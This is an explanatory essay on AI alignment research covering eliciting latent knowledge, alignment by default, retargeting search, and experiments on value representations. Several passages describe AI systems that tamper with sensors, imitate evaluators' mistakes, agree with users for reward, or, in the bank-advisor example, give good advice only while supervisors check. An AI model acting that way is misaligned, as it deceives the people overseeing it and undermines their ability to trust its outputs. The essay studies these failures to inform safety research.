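Even defining what it would mean for a machine and a person to agree about values is hard. People care about what happens in the world, such as whether a stranger is happy, and not just about what they see or believe. But the concepts behind these values, such as happiness, trees and other people, are latent variables in people's own models of the world, which they infer from what they see and hear. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) asks what these variables correspond to in the world or in a machine's model of it.

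Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She puts worlds with mass graves at the bottom, but she misses killings that never appear in the pictures. The AI could conclude that she objects only to reported killings, and steer towards worlds where killings go unreported. Asking her to rank the AI's possible actions instead would not solve the problem, because she cannot predict all their effects. Some actions may not fit her model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern thinker's.

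Choices leave values open even when the person choosing is perfectly rational. Say that her utility is u(X) + v(Z), where X is everything her actions can affect and Z is the happiness of people she will never influence. The expected utility of an action a is

E[u(X) | a] + E[v(Z)],

and the last term is the same for every action. She therefore makes the same choices whatever v is, even if v is always zero. A powerful AI might be able to affect those people, so it would need to know v. De Font-Reaulx (2023), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the general difficulty the value generalization problem. People care about much more than their actions can show, so a machine has to predict the rest from a limited sample. She can of course say that she cares about strangers, but the machine then has to work out what her words refer to.

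Wentworth argues that if the AI uses the person's model of the world, its predictions may be wrong, but if it uses a better model, her terms may no longer correspond to anything. If she values the happiness of ghosts, for example, no accurate model contains anything that matches "ghosts". "Tree" is easier, because trees are a pattern that repeats all over the Earth, and even a very different mind could notice that examining one tree gives information about others.

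De Blanc's machine had a related problem when it discovered a fifth square in its corridor, but its programmers could write down both models and search for a translation between them. Nobody can write down a person's model of the world this way. People also disagree, so someone has to decide whose values a machine should learn, and a better translation would not settle that.

### Training on human judgments

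The most direct proposal is to collect people's judgments and train a system to match them. Companies already train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. This approach relies on behaviour, since it makes the system's outputs agree with the raters' judgments on cases they can assess. Its weakness is that different ways of producing those outputs can give different results on cases the raters cannot assess.

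*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and the AI carries out the sequence they rate highest. Some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly in these cases, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow.

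The engineers therefore add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues consider what the reporter might learn if the predictor and the human each use a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The human's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the point where the diamond is and reports which of the human's categories includes that point. Another, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted footage to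 work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond in the vault? | Human simulator: is the diamond in the vault? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view of the camera | No | No |
| A robber takes it and makes the camera show a diamond | No | Yes |

People can label only the scenes in the first two rows correctly. On those scenes the reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss, so adding more such scenes cannot distinguish between them. If the labellers make any mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because it makes the same ones.

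The predictor in this example already contains the information people want, so the failure comes at the second step. The two reporters behave the same way throughout training but follow different procedures, which give different answers when it matters. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the problem originated, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

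Christiano and colleagues deliberately chose a question that is easy to understand, since everyone knows what it means for a camera to show something false. They suggest that answers to such narrow questions might be enough to define an acceptable goal even for a very powerful AI. A question about values, such as "Would people be glad of this outcome?", allows the same two kinds of answer. A reporter might give people's verdict on what really happens or their verdict on what they would see.

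If the reporters' behaviour does not distinguish them, a test of their internals might. The human simulator ignores most of the predictor's internal state, so ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to that state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would think possible after watching the footage. Changing the predictor's state would change this reporter's answers, so it would pass a simple test of causal use, but its answers would be no more honest.

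### A theorem about feedback

Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved a general version of the argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the system's own model of the world, and truthful if it is correct. Under certain conditions, a capable enough system with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful, which suggests that rewarding correct answers could produce honesty.

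Rewards come from an evaluator who also has limited information. For example, an engineer might train a system to say whether pieces of code are correct, using examples simple enough that all the engineer's labels are right. The system could then learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions would differ for code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

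Friedl and colleagues proved that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every system that is optimal under all changes of circumstances will imitate the evaluator instead of being honest. They also proved that if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not distinguish between equally capable systems may still produce an imitator.

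The theorem assumes that the human and the system describe the world with the same variables, so the problem arises even without the mismatch of world models that Wentworth worries about. But the title is stronger than the theorem supports. The second result shows only that training may go wrong, not how likely this is. It also does not cover methods that examine the system's internal states or that favour one equally capable system over another. Friedl and colleagues themselves suggest using interpretability to provide feedback.

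Real training favors some solutions over others because it tends to find simple ones first. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some but not all of the weaker model's mistakes. Harris and colleagues think systematic errors are especially likely to persist. Agreeing with the user, for example, is a simple rule that often earns a good rating.

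The method attaches a description of the evaluator to each training example. After training, it substitutes a description of an ideal evaluator to test whether the model's behaviour improves. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. If the answer was wrong, rejecting it earned 1 point and accepting it earned s points, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. The description specified how suggestible the evaluator was. The final test described an evaluator who could not be fooled, a description the model had never seen in training.

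| Training | Rate of wrongly agreeing with the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

These are averages over nine runs with different random seeds. With correct labels, the same training method produced two behaviours. In six runs the model learned to follow the label, and in the other three it kept agreeing with the user, as it had before training.

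The experiment is also easier than the vault problem. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer already earned more reward than accepting it. The model could learn to be more honest when the labels were stricter, and the test only required it to extend this pattern. In the vault problem, no training scene rewards the direct translator more than the human simulator.

In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on political writing with a progressive or conservative slant, then asked it for unbiased writing. An automated grader rated 64.8% of the results as even-handed when the training text was labelled with its slant, and 49.8% when it was not. The original model scored 82.0%, so labels reduced the harm done by biased data but did not eliminate it.

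### Alignment by default

Training on judgments would be safer if it were much easier for a system to use the right concept than to model its raters. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) describes how this might happen.

A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they do, so their values would be in it somewhere, but they would be very hard to locate. The same is true of trees in a simulation of every molecule in a forest. Yet some networks trained to predict data represent trees in a simple way, with one unit or one direction in their activations. Wentworth attributes this to "tree" being a natural abstraction. He thinks "human" is one too, and that values are a property of humans much as a branching pattern is a property of trees. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would represent human values in a simple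 way.

Engineers would then train a second system on people's judgments and let it use the first system's concepts. The judgments are only a proxy for what people value. But if the judgments are noisy, the system may do well enough by using the concept of human values and never learn to model the raters. The data have to be good enough to point to the right concept, but too poor to reveal exactly how the raters behave. Wentworth says there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions.

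The range can close quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. A learner weighs how simple a rule is against how well it fits. At first it favours "what people value" over "what raters approve of" by a million to one, because it already has a simple feature for the former. The two rules disagree on 2% of cases. In those cases the labels follow the raters' approval, except that 10% of all labels are random slips. Each case of disagreement then shifts the odds towards the raters' approval by a factor of about 6 on average. Eight such cases, or about 400 labels in total, are enough to cancel the initial preference. If 30% of the labels are slips, about 2,000 labels are needed.

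So noise helps, as Wentworth suggests, but in this example it only delays the change. Training on tens of thousands of judgments would favour the raters' approval in either case. The outcome could be better if the learner preferred the simple rule more strongly or the two rules disagreed less often.

Wentworth estimated a 10–20% chance that this second stage would work if the first did, and about a 10% chance that the whole path would work in the short term. He expected the main failure to be deception in a broad sense. Developers keep the systems that seem to work, so they may select systems that are good at seeming to work. His estimate for the long term was about half as high, because an AI aligned in this way would also have to design safe successors without anyone being sure it was aligned.

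### Whether human values resemble trees

The comparison with trees is open to doubt. Wentworth returned to it in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), which discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default. Wentworth's best guess is that Yudkowsky expects AI systems to use concepts fundamentally unlike ours, at least where it matters. Wentworth gives this view a 10–20% chance of being right, and agrees that almost every technical plan for alignment would fail if it were.

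According to a reply to the post, AI systems are likely to share many of our concepts for predicting the natural world, such as electrons, but fewer concepts that depend on the mind of whoever uses them. "Easy to understand" is an example, because what counts as easy depends on how a particular mind works. A system that never experiences effort might have no such concept, or might divide it into several kinds of difficulty. The reply includes human values among these mind-dependent concepts. If that is right, the fact that networks share concepts of trees or cars is weak evidence that they share our concept of a good life.

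Another commenter answered that predicting people requires predicting things that depend on their minds. A system that does this well would benefit from representing people's goals, since assuming that people pursue goals is an efficient way to predict them. It might also represent the values they would reach after more thought. The commenter compared this to watching a young cousin grow up and forming an idea of what the cousin will care about as an adult.

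This seems a good reason to expect some representation of human values, but it does not show that the representation is accurate enough. A system can predict most of what people do from their habits, incentives and stated opinions. It needs a fuller concept of their values only where these diverge from their values, and such situations may be rare in its data. A further reply was that neither what people think they want nor what they would endorse if they were wiser forms a coherent whole that extends far beyond ordinary circumstances. If that is right, there may be no single correct answer for the system's concept to match in the cases that matter most.

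### Retargeting the search

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes that engineers set the system's goal directly, which would avoid relying on noisy judgments. The proposal assumes that the system has an internal concept for a suitable target and a general-purpose search, a procedure that takes a goal and looks for a plan to achieve it. The engineers would find both, then make the concept the search's goal.

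The target could be "what the user intends" instead of human values. Wentworth guesses that this is more likely to be easy to express in the system's concepts. He also expects that engineers would have to repeat the procedure during training, as the search develops, and that they would probably build the target from several concepts instead of finding it ready-made.

If the method worked, it would solve the inner alignment problem, which is that a trained system may pursue something other than the objective its developers trained it on. The developers would still have to choose the target. Wentworth does not consider the method safe enough for a superintelligent system, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. The target could also lose its meaning when the system's world model changes.

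The proposal needs convergence in algorithm as well as in concepts. The network has to take a goal and then find a plan for it, and it has to store the goal separately, where engineers can replace it. Two networks could have the same concept of human values and give the same outputs even if only one had a replaceable goal. The other might have learned thousands of habits that suit its training tasks, with no single part that represents their purpose.

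Readers of *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* disagreed about the kind of network that training is likely to produce. One critic argued that a system cannot consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans when it can do only 10¹⁵ operations. It might consider ten plans, or a million, and pick the best. Most of the work would then be choosing which plans to consider, and that part might be specific to the system's original goal. Another reader cited the chess program Stockfish, which combines search with specialised rules for judging whether a position is likely to win. If someone gave it a goal about its number of pawns instead, the search could still run, but the rules about winning would no longer guide the search.

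Wentworth replied that a system can generate such shortcuts automatically. To find a route through a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a guide. This works for any destination in the maze, so the shortcut depends on the environment and not on the goal. He also gave the example of a person whose job over a couple of years included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and getting books shipped abroad by Christmas. People can take on tasks like these because they can search for ways to reach new goals, although Wentworth accepts that most people rely on habit most of the time.

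A search often calls itself to solve smaller problems, and Wentworth wants to replace only the goal of the outermost search, leaving the system free to set its own subgoals. In the discussion, his critic accepted that a trained system could have this structure, but still expected search to play a smaller part than habits tuned to the training tasks. The interchange tests of causal abstraction are a natural way to check whether a given network has this structure. However, Méloux and colleagues showed with XOR networks that more than one algorithm can pass such a test.

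### Representing values without pursuing them

A system can represent someone's values accurately and use them for another purpose. A con artist, for example, may understand very well what his victim cares about. One comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* compares an AI to an actor who plays a serial killer convincingly without any urge to kill. Similarly, the commenter who expected AI systems to represent human values saw little reason to expect those representations to shape the systems' own goals in a way we would like.

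Two hypothetical systems advise a bank's customers, and they have equally accurate concepts of what each customer values. The first gives the advice that scores highest on this concept. The second aims to sell as many products as possible, but supervisors block any advice that is bad for the customer, so it uses the concept to predict what they will block. During training the supervisors check everything, so both systems give the same advice. If the checks stop, the second system will start recommending whatever sells best.

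The usual tests cannot distinguish these systems during training. Their outputs match, and a probe could read the customer's values from either. Removing the concept would disrupt both, since the first system could no longer rank its options and the second could no longer predict the supervisors. The fourth step therefore requires more than causal use of the concept. The system must use it as a goal, not just as a fact about other people.

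Engineers could distinguish the two systems with a more specific intervention that changes only the system's internal estimate of whether a supervisor will check the advice. This would change the second system's advice but not the first's. But engineers would have to locate that estimate as well as the concept of value, and know enough about the procedure to predict what each kind of system would do.

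The example also shows why better concepts do not always make a system safer. Accurate concepts help engineers who can find them and control how the system uses them. But if the second system represented the customers' values more accurately, it would also be better at passing inspection and appearing aligned.

### Experiments on value representations

Experiments so far address parts of this argument. The most direct evidence about agreement between machines and people comes from Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They collected people's value judgments about short descriptions of actions, covering ten aspects of human values such as ethics, honesty and fairness. They also asked people and several language models how similar the actions were. AI agents then repeatedly chose actions and received rewards that reflected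 the value judgments.

Wynn and colleagues found that representations more like people's allowed systems to explore more safely and generalise better. This makes sense because if a system treats reading a friend's diary as similar to opening her letters, a low reward for one will also steer it away from the other. A system that groups the diary with other books might have to do both before learning that people object.

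This result supports the claim that people's values can be easier for a system to learn when its representations agree with theirs. It concerns the second step, where evidence is limited. The experiment supplied human judgments as rewards, so it did not require finding a concept of value inside a model. It also tested ordinary choices among listed actions, not a powerful search for new ones.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values in language models by asking each model to choose between many pairs of outcomes described in words, then fitting a utility function to its choices. The choices of larger models were more consistent with a single utility function, and the utilities of more capable models were more alike. But this convergence came with some preferences that most people would reject, such as placing different values on human lives in different countries.

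These utilities summarise what the models chose when asked. Mazeika and colleagues could also decode utilities from the models' activations using probes, but this does not show that a model carrying out a task would pursue the outcomes it prefers.

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested whether a representation found in a model affects its behaviour. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Soligo and colleagues produced this effect in Qwen2.5-14B using only nine simple adapters added to the network, and found a direction in the altered model's activations that was associated with the bad behaviour. Removing the same direction from other versions of the model, which had learned from different harmful data, also greatly reduced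 their bad behaviour.

This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because changing the representation changed what the models did. But all the versions came from the same original model, which may have had the direction before fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show that separately trained models converge on it. A direction that makes answers harmful is also much less than a concept of what people value. It might let engineers suppress a known kind of bad behaviour without providing a goal for a system to pursue.

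### What each proposal requires

The proposals ask for different kinds of agreement, and none of them can use agreement between models as a substitute for agreement with people.

| Proposal | Agreement it requires | Between whom, and over which cases |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human judgments | Behaviour | The system and people, over every case it will meet, although raters can check only some of them |
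| Training an honest reporter | Concepts, and a procedure that translates the predictor's beliefs instead of imitating people's | The predictor and people, including cases where the evidence would mislead people |
| Describing an ideal evaluator, as in Harris and colleagues | The concept of an ideal evaluator, and behaviour that follows it | The system and the people who write the description, beyond the kinds of evaluator used in training |
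| Learning from human-like representations, as in Wynn and colleagues | Similarities between actions | The system and people, over the actions it may choose |
| *Alignment By Default* | Concepts, and a procedure that uses the concept of human values instead of a model of the raters | The system and people, including cases that strong optimisation produces |
| Retargeting the search | Concepts, and a procedure with a separable goal | The system and people for the concept, including cases that the search produces; the network and the engineers' description of it for the procedure |
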